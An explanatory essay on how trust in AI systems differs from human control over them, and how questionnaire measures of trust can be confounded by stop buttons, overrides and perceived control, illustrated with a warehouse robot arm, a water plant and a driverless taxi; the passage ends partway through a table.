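# Trust and control in human-AI teams: how they differ and what happens to measurement when they are confused

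## Trust, reliance and how questionnaires measure them

Researchers in psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) want to know when people trust an AI system that shares a task with them, whether that trust matches what the system can do, and how it changes the way people work. They cannot observe trust directly, so they often use questionnaires. After the task, participants rate how strongly they agree with each of several statements about the AI.

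Suppose a warehouse worker packs boxes beside an AI-controlled robot arm, which she can stop at once by pressing a red button. At the end of the week, she marks 6 out of 7 beside the statement "I trust the AI". She may think well of the arm after watching it for five days, or she may find it erratic and feel at ease only because of the button. We can't tell which from the score alone. A manager who took the score as a judgment of the AI might decide that the button was no longer necessary, which would be a bad mistake if the worker was relying on it to feel at ease.

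### Two definitions of trust

Researchers on AI take their definition of trust mostly from two papers, both older than the systems they now study. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wrote about people at work, such as a manager and an employee. They define trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" when it expects the other to do something that matters to it. The definition applies "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Being vulnerable, in their sense, means having something important to lose.

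Researchers disagree about what the last clause implies for a person who has a stop button. Many readers never see the clause because people quoting the definition often leave it out. Mayer and Davis omitted it when they restated the definition in a later paper. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, also omits it.

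The other definition comes from engineering. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, wrote about autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Their definition doesn't mention monitoring or control, although they quote Mayer and colleagues' definition in full and call it the most widely used.

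Lee and See define trust as an attitude rather than a willingness so that it stays separate from intention and behaviour. In the model they borrow from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Workload and self-confidence also affect what an operator does, so a researcher who counts intention or behaviour as trust will attribute the effects of those factors to trust.

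One paper therefore defines trust as a willingness and the other as an attitude. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, illustrate the difference with a car's navigation system. A driver may say that she trusts it to find the best route at rush hour but still take her usual road. They interpret what she says as expressing an attitude and how she drives as expressing an intention. They propose calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and reserving "trust" for the intention.

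The two definitions are closer than their labels suggest, since both place trust after the person's judgement of the other party and before the act. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person already has some degree of willingness, compares it with the risk in the situation, and then acts or holds back. Wisniewski and colleagues treat the willingness as the result of that comparison. Mayer and colleagues also call the willingness an attitude at one point, and they hold that nobody runs a risk merely by having it.

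It is harder to say whether either definition can apply to a machine. Mayer and colleagues restrict theirs to a party that the trusting person sees as acting with a will of its own. They write that a farmer who plants in spring takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Some philosophers hold that AI is like the weather in this respect, and that people can only rely on it. Everett and colleagues reply that people may still *treat* an AI as something they can trust, whatever the philosophers conclude. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That result shows that the phrase makes sense to people but not what they mean by it, which is also the problem with the packer's 6.

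### Perceived trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Everett and colleagues find that researchers use "trust" to mean an opinion, a willingness or a behaviour, and ask them to say which one they mean.

*Perceived trustworthiness* is a person's opinion of the qualities that would make a system worth trusting. Mayer and colleagues name ability, benevolence (wanting to do the other person good) and integrity (keeping to principles which that person accepts). Everett and colleagues distinguish perceived from actual trustworthiness because the opinion can be too low or too high. For example, a dangerous robot arm may look safe because it moves smoothly.

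*Trust* is the willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does, given what one expects of it. A person can have a good opinion of a system and still be unwilling to be vulnerable to it. Some people are readier to trust than others before they know anything about the other party, a trait that Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust. Reassuring qualities such as predictability do not always make people willing to be vulnerable. Mayer and colleagues describe a superior who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Because his staff know exactly how he will react, they are less inclined to tell him anything.

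*Reliance* is the behaviour of letting the system's output or action stand. The packer relies on the arm when she keeps her eyes on her own box as the arm swings past.

Trust and reliance can diverge. In a cross-cultural study by Everett and colleagues, so far available only as a preprint, participants received moral advice from AI and human advisers. They reported less trust in the AI advisers, yet they revised their own judgements to a similar extent after either kind of advice. A researcher who had recorded only the revisions would have concluded that people trust both equally. These revisions could be seen as persuasion rather than reliance, and Everett and colleagues concede that much of the literature describes them that way. The opposite pattern, trust without reliance, also occurs and does not raise this objection. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend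 to use it but do not have time to switch it on.

A stop button could create the same gap between trust and reliance. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person acts on trust when it exceeds the perceived risk, which includes only factors outside the relationship with the trusted party. If the button counts as one of those factors, installing it could lower the perceived risk and lead the packer to leave the arm alone more often, even though her trust in the AI had not changed.

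Everett and colleagues think it is difficult, "and perhaps not even desirable", to separate trust from a person's expectations of what a system can do, and many questionnaires mix the two. Mixing them seems reasonable in a general survey of attitudes to AI, but it is a poor choice for studying the effect of the stop button, because the button may change the packer's behaviour or willingness without changing her opinion of the AI.

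Reliance is a sensible thing to record when a person works with a tool that has one narrow function, because the person mostly chooses whether to use it. In a team, by contrast, members have a good deal of autonomy and none has complete control over the others, according to *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies. Members have to coordinate the timing of their joint decisions. They also have to cooperate by aligning their goals and sometimes giving up a benefit of their own. By this standard, a robot arm that repeats one movement all day is a tool. It starts to resemble a teammate when the AI chooses which orders to fill first, and it and the packer have to work around each other's choices. For this reason, the committee objects to research that treats trust as only reliance or compliance. Its account also implies that a person normally has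 partial control over an AI teammate, though control can take several forms.

### How a questionnaire turns answers into a score

Psychologists call trust a *construct*: a quantity that they infer from answers or behaviour because they cannot observe it. Each statement in a questionnaire is an *item*. Imagine that a researcher gives the warehouse's packers these four, each with a range from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly):

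1. The AI moves the arm reliably.
2. I would let the AI move the arm while I reach into the same box.
3. I can stop the arm whenever I need to.
4. I feel in control when I work with the arm.

The researcher averages the four answers into a *scale score* and treats it as the measure of the packer's trust. Suppose two packers both score 5. One answers 7, 7, 3, 3 because she thinks highly of the AI but doubts that she could stop it. The other answers 3, 3, 7, 7 because she doubts the AI but is confident that she could stop it.

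The items differ in their *referent*, the thing each one is about. Item 1 is about the AI, while item 3 is about the packer's power to stop the arm. Item 2 comes closest to trust as a willingness, but a packer may still answer it with the button in mind. Using a single item, "How much do you trust the AI?", would not solve this problem. Wisniewski and colleagues argue that such an item captures perceived trustworthiness rather than trust. It also leaves out what the packer trusts the AI to do, which Mayer and colleagues would want specified. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, advise researchers to use one-item measures only when they have no alternative.

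Researchers have several ways to check a scale. They usually report its *internal consistency*, the degree to which people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the rest. The common measure is *Cronbach's alpha*. For items whose answers spread equally widely, it is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they show no such tendency. Say that items 1 and 2 correlate at 0.7, that items 3 and 4 do so as well, and that each of the first two correlates with each of the last two at only 0.3. The average over the six pairs is 0.43, and alpha comes to 0.75. By a widespread convention anything above 0.7 is acceptable, so this scale passes, even though half of it is about a button.

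Longer scales pass more easily. With sixteen items and the same average correlation, alpha would be 0.92. Everett and colleagues list a similar published scale, a sixteen-item measure of trust in AI with an overall alpha of 0.95. One of its items begins "I feel in control when operating". Its designers placed that item in a subscale for user autonomy, but a researcher who reports only the overall score will count it as trust. A high alpha shows that the answers are correlated, but not that trust is the reason.

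*Factor analysis* identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, and represents what each group has in common as a *factor*. With the correlations above, it would find one factor behind items 1 and 2 and another behind items 3 and 4, a sign that the four items may not all measure the same thing.

This warning can fail to appear. Suppose the packers with a stop button also work with more reliable arms. They will tend to rate all four items high, while the packers without one will tend to rate them all low. If this raises the correlation between the two pairs of items from 0.3 to 0.5, alpha increases to 0.84 and the second factor accounts for less of the variation than a single item does. Researchers who follow a common rule of thumb would drop that factor and report the remaining one as trust.

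Factor analysis can also produce the opposite error, splitting one construct into two factors. Walker and colleagues point out that a second factor often appears only because some items are worded negatively, such as "The arm is erratic", and people respond differently to negative statements. The number of factors is evidence of how many constructs a scale measures, but researchers also need to read the items.

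A measure has *construct validity* if its scores support conclusions about the construct it is named after. Walker and colleagues regard this as the main criterion for any measure. To assess it, researchers can look at whether trust scores fall when the arm begins to drop boxes, or whether they agree with scores from other trust scales. Agreement between scales is weak evidence here, because if both contain items about control, those items will account for part of the agreement.

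*Discriminant validity* is the part of construct validity most relevant to the packer's 6. It is evidence that two scales for different constructs measure different things. To test for it, the researcher would write a separate scale for how much control the packers believe they have, give them both scales, and check whether the trust scores carry information that the control scores do not. If the two sets of scores nearly duplicate each other, the researcher has no good reason to call one trust and the other control. Everett and colleagues tabulate twelve scales for trust in AI and related systems, along with some of the checks each has undergone. They list this kind of check, which they call divergent validity, for one of the twelve.

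## What "control" means in a human-AI team

"Control" has many meanings, so a researcher has to decide what a control scale should ask about before checking whether it measures something different from a trust scale. *A Guide to Constructs of Control* (Skinner, 1996) analyses more than 100 psychological terms related to control. It distinguishes between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. It also distinguishes the agents, means and ends of control, which are roughly who has it, what they use and what they want to bring about. The warehouse packer (the agent) presses a button (the means) to keep the arm from hitting her (the end). The same button gives her no say in which orders the AI fills first, so she could truthfully answer "How much control do you have?" with either "a lot" or "hardly any".

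### The power to intervene and its use

*Available control* is the power a person has to direct, stop or override a system, whether or not she uses it. The packer has only a little, since her button can only stop the arm. Designers of human-machine teams often aim for more. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez et al., 2018), a handbook from the US research organisation MITRE, calls the quality they want *directability*. People can easily change what a directable system works on and in what order. They can also stop it, switch it between levels of automation, or take over by hand. The guide justifies directability on the grounds that people know things the system does not and are accountable for the result.

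Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, call control the main way to reduce a person's vulnerability to a machine, and quote three of the guide's requirements as an example. The first is that the operator can redirect the system when the situation changes or when she knows something its algorithms do not cover. In the warehouse, the packer could send the arm to another shelf after noticing that a stack of boxes was about to fall. The second is that she can override the automation and take partial or full manual control, perhaps by steering the arm with a joystick. The third is that the automation never removes her from the command role, so the AI could not lock the joystick even if it calculated that she was slower.

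A power is of little use if the person has no time to exercise it. The guide recommends an on/off switch that is quick and easy to use, and Greenberg and Marble object to machines that hand a task back with too little time or information for the person to do it. The guide also recommends keeping the automation subordinate to the operator at all times, but it then recommends that designers consider giving the automation the final say in some time-critical decisions. A designer who followed the second of these recommendations would take away the packer's control just when the arm might hit her.

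McDermott and colleagues treat trust as a separate theme. They want *calibrated* trust, which means that people understand when to trust the system and how much. Most of the trust requirements concern information. The system should show in which situations it is reliable and how certain its sources are. A designer could meet every requirement for directability and none of the requirements for trust, which would give the packer a button and a joystick without knowing when to use them.

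*Exercised control* is a person's actual use of her power to monitor the system, correct it or take over from it. The packer exercises control when she watches the arm, changes an instruction that the AI has misread, or presses the button.

A person can have an override and never use it, for reasons unrelated to trust. Aircraft, for example, carry collision-avoidance systems that steer them apart in an emergency. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains that a pilot can override such a system, but the standard policy is to defer to it when there is only a split second to act, with exceptions such as when the other pilot is obviously overriding his own system. A pilot who does not override the system may trust it completely or may only be following the policy.

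An experiment with a simulated rescue robot shows how much available and exercised control can differ. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people to search a disaster site for a victim. Participants could steer the robot with a joypad, or click on a map and let it drive to that point. Ten of them had sole control over switching between the two modes. These ten could have taken over at any moment, but the robot drove itself 80% of the time on average. Some of this had little to do with trust, because each run included a 30-second puzzle that the researchers had told participants to prioritize.

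The other ten participants had the same joypad, but the robot's AI could also switch modes when the robot made less progress than a planning program predicted. These participants therefore shared the power to switch modes, which the first group had to themselves. They used self-driving 77% of the time, about as much as the first group.

### Believing in control and wanting it

*Perceived control* is how much control a person believes she has. The packer underestimates her control if nobody has told her about the joystick, and overestimates it if the wire behind her button has come loose. Much of the relevant evidence concerns the closely related *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions.

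People can feel in control even when a machine ignores some of their commands. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), participants used the left and right keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot reacted late, which made the task hard. Participants did better and felt more in control when the computer ignored their mistaken key presses than when the dot obeyed every press, although the computer had discarded a large proportion of their commands.

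Success alone can make people feel more in control. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), participants steered a dot past obstacles to a target that changed unpredictably between white and blue. They succeeded if the target was white when the dot arrived and failed if it was blue. The steering was almost identical in both cases, but participants reported more control over the dot after a success. They also reported more control when the dot reacted faster, so the ratings partly reflected the control they had. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on agency, ratings follow performance even when people know that outside factors largely determined it.

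This makes it hard to measure trust and control separately. If the arm works well all week, the packer may agree more strongly with "I feel in control when I work with the arm" for that reason alone. Her opinion of the AI will probably improve too, so her trust and control scores would both rise even though her button had not changed. The evidence comes from simple laboratory tasks, so the effect may be weaker in a warehouse, where the packer has plenty of time to learn what the button does.

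Help from a computer can also weaken the sense of agency. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, another review, describes an experiment in which Coyle and colleagues had a computer help people click on a target with a mouse. A tone followed each click, and participants estimated the delay. People tend to underestimate the time between an action and its effect when they feel they caused the effect, so a short estimate is an indirect sign of agency. The underestimation persisted with mild help but weakened significantly with medium and high levels of help. Wen and colleagues studied a different kind of help and measured agency differently, so the two results do not contradict each other. But researchers should not assume that every kind of successful assistance makes people feel in control.

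Control settings that do nothing may also please people. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with settings, whether or not the settings worked. However, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. Satisfaction is only indirect evidence of perceived control, since a person may like having settings without believing they do much.

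*Desire for control* is how much control a person wants, regardless of how much she has. Greenberg and Marble write that a person who desires control refuses the vulnerability she would accept if she trusted. This describes a packer who wants a joystick because she is afraid of the arm, but not a colleague who thinks the arm works well and wants one because she is bored.

*Locus of control* is a personality trait, unrelated to any particular machine. People with an *internal* locus believe that what happens in their lives depends mainly on their own actions, while those with an *external* locus attribute it to luck, fate or powerful others. Removing the packer's button would immediately reduce her available control, but there is no reason to expect it to change her locus of control.

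Locus of control may still affect trust scores. Chiou and colleagues gave participants a standard locus-of-control questionnaire. Among the ten participants in the group where only the human could switch modes, those with a more internal locus reported less trust in the robot (a correlation of −0.67). The researchers suggest that these people feel solely responsible for the task and are therefore reluctant to hand it over. Yet locus of control did not correlate with how long the robot drove itself, although reluctant people would be expected to let it drive less. It also did not correlate with trust in the group where the robot could switch modes too.

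This is weak evidence. Each group had only ten people, none of the 20 had an external locus, and the researchers tested the trait against many other measures, so one sizeable correlation could easily be a coincidence. They also acknowledge a gap in their trust questionnaire. One item was "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time". When the AI can switch modes, "the right thing" might mean driving well or knowing when to take over from the person, and the answers do not show which the participants had in mind.

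### Meaningful human control

"Control" has another sense in debates about autonomous weapons, where *meaningful human control* is the principle that humans should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. The principle requires more than a human operator's presence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the example of an operator whose job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The operator affects what happens but has too little information, or too few options, to influence it sensibly.

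They propose two conditions that a system must meet. The *tracking* condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so that it would behave differently if either were different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Its answers were right until somebody showed it a husky in the snow. A robot arm could fail in the same way if it had learned to stop for yellow gloves rather than for human hands. It would seem safe while the packers wore their gloves, but it would not stop for a bare hand.

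The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The two groups together have the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility, but no individual has both, so the weapon fails the condition.

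Meaningful human control does not depend on how much power the user has, because the system may track the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers rather than the user's. The warehouse arm could satisfy both conditions without a button if it responded properly to people's safety and an engineer understood it and took responsibility for it. The packer's button alone satisfies neither condition. A researcher therefore cannot find out whether the arm is under meaningful human control by asking the packer how much control she has. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee think that the two conditions do not fully deal with problems that arise from moment to moment as people and AI work together. They propose supplementing them with *responsivity*, an AI's ability to anticipate what would be useful and provide it.

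### Four combinations of trust and control

A person's trust in an AI and the control available to them can each be high or low. The table gives an invented case for each combination, with the person's rating of "I trust this system" on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | High available control | Low available control |
|---|---|---|
| High trust in the AI | The day engineer at a water plant trusts the AI and can override it. She marks 6. | A taxi passenger trusts the AI that drives her and cannot intervene. She marks 6. |
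| Low trust in the AI | The night engineer trusts only the override. He marks 6. | A courier distrusts the AI that plans his route but has to follow it. He marks 2. |

At the water plant, an AI decides how much chlorine to add, and either engineer can switch to manual dosing within seconds. The day engineer has checked the AI's doses against her own calculations for a year. She would let it keep dosing even if the override broke, so her rating of 6 mostly reflects trust in the AI.

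The night engineer has seen the AI get the dose wrong after heavy rain. He leaves it running because an alarm would warn him of a bad dose long before the water reached anybody's tap, and he could correct it. His rating of 6 reflects *confidence in the outcome*, the expectation that a task will end well because either the AI does it properly or somebody catches the errors. His reading of the question is valid because "this system" can mean the AI alone or the AI together with the alarm, the override and the engineer on duty. If he had taken it to mean the AI alone, he would have marked 2 while holding the same beliefs. To tell the engineers apart, a researcher could ask how they would answer if the override were out of order. The day engineer would probably stay close to 6, and the night engineer would drop to about 2.

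The passenger is riding in a driverless taxi with no controls within reach. Her rating of 6 cannot reflect confidence in her own ability to step in, so it may be the best measure of trust in the AI among the four. But if she believes that the company's staff watch every car and would stop it in an emergency, she is partly rating the staff's control over the car. She also had some control before the ride began, since she could have taken the bus.

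The courier has no such choice, because his employer forbids him to leave the planned route and he can't afford to lose the job. His rating of 2 accurately records his distrust, although he relies on the AI all day. He is vulnerable to what the AI does, but not willingly. His rating could still mislead if he suspected that his employer would read the answers, because he might then mark 5 to protect himself.

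The table sorts people by their actual control, but they answer based on how much control they believe they have. Suppose the override at the water plant failed last week and nobody noticed. The night engineer would still mark 6, even though he now has no more power over the AI than the courier has.

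## The argument that control leaves no room for trust

If Greenberg and Marble are right, the night engineer's 6 does not measure trust at all. In *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, they discuss an experiment whose participants reported more trust in a robot that they controlled. They ask what the experiment really measured, if trust means being willing to be vulnerable whatever control one has. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

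1. To trust a machine is to be willing to be vulnerable to what it does.
2. Control is the main means by which people reduce that vulnerability.
3. So the more control a person has, the less there is for trust to do.
4. So a rating that rises when a person gains control is not measuring trust.

They put the last step as a question, but the context leaves little doubt about their answer.

### Vulnerability and the means of reducing it

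Greenberg and Marble define vulnerability as being subject to physical, psychological or financial harm. They complain that engineers tend to replace it with risk or uncertainty, which are easier to quantify. To show what this leaves out, they consider the sentence "I trust the machine to fold my laundry." The speaker may mean only that she believes the machine will succeed, or she may mean that she is willing to accept a poor outcome if it fails. Greenberg and Marble count only that willingness as trust.

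This makes the effect of a stop button hard to interpret. The button makes the arm's mistakes less dangerous without giving the warehouse packer any reason to expect fewer of them. She may look more willing to be vulnerable even though she is accepting less vulnerability than before.

Their broad idea of harm includes worry and disappointment, which a button may do little to prevent. A packer who keeps her hand over the button all day is unlikely to get hit, but she may go home exhausted from watching.

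They have also tried to create vulnerability in an experiment. They doubted that the usual method, a game in which participants risk money the researchers have given them, made most people feel vulnerable. So they built a virtual-reality escape room where a person and a robot must cooperate to solve puzzles. The person can fall from heights or into pits of hazards, and the robot can save or betray her. Nobody is in real danger of falling, and a participant could presumably leave by taking off the headset. If this counts as vulnerability, then trust depends on how vulnerable people feel, and control would likewise affect trust through what people believe about it.

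Control reduces vulnerability, and so does reliability. Greenberg and Marble accept the parallel, and write that trust is almost irrelevant when a machine's behaviour never varies. But this is a problem for their conclusion. If a trust rating became suspect whenever it rose as vulnerability fell, researchers would also have to doubt ratings that rise when the arm becomes more reliable. That would be absurd, because evidence of reliability is one of the best reasons to trust a machine.

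The button also differs from reliability in that it protects the packer without giving her any reason to expect better of the AI. This is a sounder objection to a rating that rises with control than the point that control makes her less vulnerable, because trust depends on what one expects of the other party.

How much trust a situation requires is also different from how much trust a person has. Mayer and colleagues agree that people need trust only where there is risk, and they expect it to matter more as companies cut back on supervision. But in their model a person takes a risk only when she acts on her trust, so she can have it even when nothing is at stake. A firefighter has no need for courage on her day off, but she is no less brave. Because of the override at the water plant, the day engineer likewise has little need for trust, but her 6 is still an accurate measure of the trust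 she has.

### What "irrespective" means

Greenberg and Marble base their challenge to the robot experiment on the last clause of Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The words support only the reading that trust does not depend on whether one has control. They don't support the reading that trust exists only where one has no control, because something that exists irrespective of control can exist with or without it.

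Mayer and colleagues' advice on measurement supports the same conclusion. They suggest measuring risk-taking by looking for behaviour that involves vulnerability and a lack of ability to monitor or control, and measuring trust separately, with a survey or similar method that asks about the willingness to be vulnerable. Lack of control is therefore part of acting on trust, and a person who has control can still be willing to be vulnerable.

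The grammar leaves a smaller ambiguity. "Irrespective" may describe the packer's willingness, so that she is willing to be vulnerable to the arm whether or not she can stop it, or her expectation, so that she expects the arm to behave well whether or not she is watching. The difference hardly matters for measurement, since on either reading installing a stop button should not by itself raise her trust score.

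A looser interpretation of the clause would avoid this result. It may mean only that the definition covers people both with and without control, leaving open whether those with control are more willing to be vulnerable. The model proposed by Wisniewski and colleagues would allow such a difference, because it defines trust as an intention that depends partly on perceived risk. If a button lowers the risk the packer perceives, her trust in this sense can rise even though her attitude to the AI hasn't changed, and a higher rating of that intention would then be accurate.

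But Mayer and colleagues probably meant something stricter. They describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he doesn't trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. The employee appears to trust the colleague, they write, but he perceives little risk. If willingness that depended on the manager's threat could count as trust, they would have no reason to deny that he trusts his colleague.

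Greenberg and Marble seem to use the clause in both of its main senses. When they ask what a "trust" rating can be measuring if it depends on control, they assume that trust is independent of control, so the rating should stay level when people gain control. When they write that increased control "squarely eliminates the opportunity for trust", they come close to assuming that trust requires a lack of control. In that case the rating should fall, or asking people to rate their trust should stop making sense, so a rating that rises fits neither assumption.

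The rating could still be valid, because control may bring other changes with it. Suppose the packer gets a joystick, uses it to send the arm into awkward corners, and discovers that the AI places boxes more precisely than she had thought. She now thinks better of the AI and has good reason to be more willing to work beside it. Her trust score should rise, even though it would not have risen without the joystick. To interpret the rise, a researcher would need to know whether the packer had learned something about the AI or simply felt safer.

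### The vulnerability that control leaves

Control is rarely complete, and people who have it may not use it in time. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Both crews had control available but did not exercise it, so it did not prevent either accident.

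These accidents suggest that trust can make an override less protective. Suppose the robot arm swings towards the packer once in every 1,000 movements. If she watches closely and presses the button soon enough nine times out of ten, the arm will hit her once in 10,000 movements. Now suppose she comes to trust the AI, looks away more often, and presses the button soon enough only half the time. The arm will hit her once in 2,000 movements, five times as often, even though the button is the same. Trust therefore can't be just what is left to do after control has reduced the danger, because trust also affects how far control reduces the danger.

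Greenberg and Marble themselves call some vulnerability "ultimately unmitigable", and conclude that designers of autonomous teammates should accept that machines will be imperfect and make them fail safely. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that control eliminates the opportunity for trust, because people who remain vulnerable still have something to trust the machine with.

The two claims are compatible if they concern different machines. Greenberg and Marble write that trying to control every possible outcome of a machine's behaviour reduces the machine to a tool. They may mean that complete control would eliminate the opportunity for trust, while any machine with some independence leaves people vulnerable. But then their strongest claim applies to very few AI systems with an override. The packer can stop the arm and the night engineer can correct a wrong dose, but the AI still chooses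 the arm's next move and the dose. The override therefore reduces the opportunity for trust without removing it.

The risk that remains may also matter most. An override works best against slow, obvious errors. It offers little protection against an arm that moves faster than the packer can react, or against a wrong dose that doesn't set off the alarm. Even the night engineer, who distrusts the AI, is vulnerable to such errors when he leaves it running.

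The claim that control and trust compete is more plausible for exercised control. In *How much do you trust me?*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023) propose that a person's trust in another party depends on how well she expects things to go and how little she intends to monitor. Monitoring here includes stepping in to correct problems, but it counts only if it uses her resources, such as three hours a week spent supervising a doctoral student. They quote the philosopher Annette Baier, who had earlier held that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits".

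On this account, a packer who plans to watch the arm all day trusts it less than a colleague who expects the same results and plans to ignore it. Having an override button doesn't lower the packer's trust unless she intends to put effort into using it. Loi and colleagues can therefore explain why people think of control as the opposite of trust without implying that everyone who has an override lacks trust.

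Their account has trouble with protection that takes almost no effort. The night engineer's alarm watches the chlorine for him, so he hardly has to monitor anything. If he also expects the water to be safe, a researcher could conclude that he trusts the AI a good deal. To avoid this, the researcher would have to ask what he would expect of the AI without the alarm.

### Taking the override away

That question suggests a different way to reconcile trust with control. We might say that a person who has an override trusts the AI if she would still willingly accept its actions without the override. This definition is *counterfactual* because it depends on what she would do if her situation were different. Mayer and colleagues reason similarly about people who behave predictably under strong control mechanisms, pointing out that others might be unwilling to be vulnerable to these people without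 the mechanisms.

The counterfactual definition has clear advantages. Under it, the day engineer can trust the AI even though she can overrule it at any moment, and it explains why the night engineer does not trust it. It also fits the "irrespective" clause, because giving a person an override need not change what she would accept without one.

It works less well in the other direction, because a person may refuse to go without an override for reasons other than distrust. One is perceived risk, which Mayer and colleagues weigh against trust. Suppose both could be scored on a single scale, and the day engineer's trust in the AI is 5. With the override, she puts the risk at 2 and lets the AI run. Without it, she puts the risk at 4 on a dry day and still lets the AI run, but after heavy rain she puts it at 6 and would switch to manual dosing. Her trust is 5 throughout, but her answer to the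 counterfactual question depends on the weather she has in mind.

She might also refuse because she is accountable for the water. She could insist on an override even for an AI she trusted completely, just as a careful accountant asks honest colleagues for receipts. Her willingness to go without the override would therefore be good evidence of trust, but her refusal is much weaker evidence of distrust.

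Without the word "willingly", the definition would require only that people go on accepting the AI's actions. The courier, who can't afford to refuse his route, would then count as trusting the AI that plans it.

A researcher also has to decide how much protection to take away. A question that removed the staff who watch over the taxi passenger might still leave the seat belt, the traffic laws and the company's fear of lawsuits. If it removed every protection, hardly anybody would accept a ride, and we would learn little about the AI from the answers. It is sensible to name the one protection under study, such as the packer's button, and keep the rest the same.

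Finally, people may not know what they would do without control. A packer who has always had a button has to imagine working without one, and she may be wrong about how she would feel. Her control may even have kept her from finding out. Mayer and colleagues warn that a strong control system can hinder the growth of trust, because people may attribute good behaviour to the controls instead of to good character. Something similar could happen with an AI, even though it doesn't behave better out of fear of a button. If the packer stops the arm every time it comes close, she never sees whether it would have avoided her.

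### Trust in a system under full control

The counterfactual definition is needed only if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and the National Academies committee adopts their definition for AI teammates. A person can have this attitude towards an AI that she could overrule at any moment. The day engineer thinks that the AI will help her keep the water safe, and remembering the override does not change her opinion. If a colleague took the override away, she might intend to act differently the next day, but Lee and See keep intentions separate from trust.

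Lee and See's reply has a limit, because they define trust for situations of "uncertainty and vulnerability" and say it plays no role when a person doesn't depend on the other party for anything related to her goals. If the packer steered every movement of the arm herself and the AI decided nothing, she would have no reason to trust or distrust the AI, and Lee and See would have to agree with Greenberg and Marble.

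But a person can have full power to overrule an AI and still be uncertain and vulnerable enough for trust to matter, because overruling an AI is very different from making all its decisions. If the water plant had an override that always worked and an alarm that never missed a wrong dose, the engineers could be certain that no bad water would reach the town. They would still depend on the AI to get the dose right most of the time, since otherwise they would lose time and sleep correcting it.

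Greenberg and Marble could object that such an attitude is only a belief about performance, like the belief that the machine will succeed in folding the laundry. In their view, machines cannot be benevolent or have integrity as people can, so a machine's trustworthiness is little more than reliability, and they would prefer researchers to call it that. Lee and See would disagree, because they treat the attitude as an emotional evaluation that rests on beliefs. On their view, two engineers who agree about how often the AI is right could still trust it to different degrees.

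This part of the disagreement is largely about what to call trust, so an experiment cannot settle it. Whichever definition a researcher chooses, Greenberg and Marble's argument supports the claim that trust and control are different and that either can change without the other, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that control excludes trust. An electrician can give the packer a stop button in an afternoon without teaching her anything about the AI. The day engineer spent a year checking the AI's doses and came to expect more of it, while her override stayed the same. If the packer's trust score goes up after the button is installed, the researcher has to find out whether she has become more willing to be vulnerable to the AI, or expects more of it, before reporting that she trusts it more.

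## The arguments for joining trust and control

A packer deciding whether to work beside the robot arm wants to know whether she will get hurt. The AI and the stop button both affect that, so she has little reason to separate them. Researchers who study companies and their business partners often start from the similar question of how people can feel sure enough of someone else to depend on them. Many conclude that trust and control belong together, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

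### Four claims about how trust and control relate

People who say that trust and control belong together may be making any of these claims:

1. Trust and control are one construct, so a questionnaire can measure it with items about either.
2. They are opposite ends of one scale, because controlling somebody amounts to distrusting them.
3. They are substitutes, so a person who has plenty of one can manage with little of the other.
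4. They support each other, so that having more of one can lead to more of the other.

Only perceived control could be the same construct as trust, since available control can change without the packer noticing.

Suppose a researcher measures perceived control and trust in the AI among several hundred packers, then gives a stop button to some of those who don't have one. The table shows what each claim predicts. The last column describes a packer who has just received her button and has learned nothing new about the AI.

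| If trust and control are ... | Scores across all packers | Trust after a packer gets a button |
|---|---|---|
| one construct | rise and fall together, apart from random error | rises along with perceived control |
| opposite ends of one scale | move in opposite directions, apart from random error | falls |
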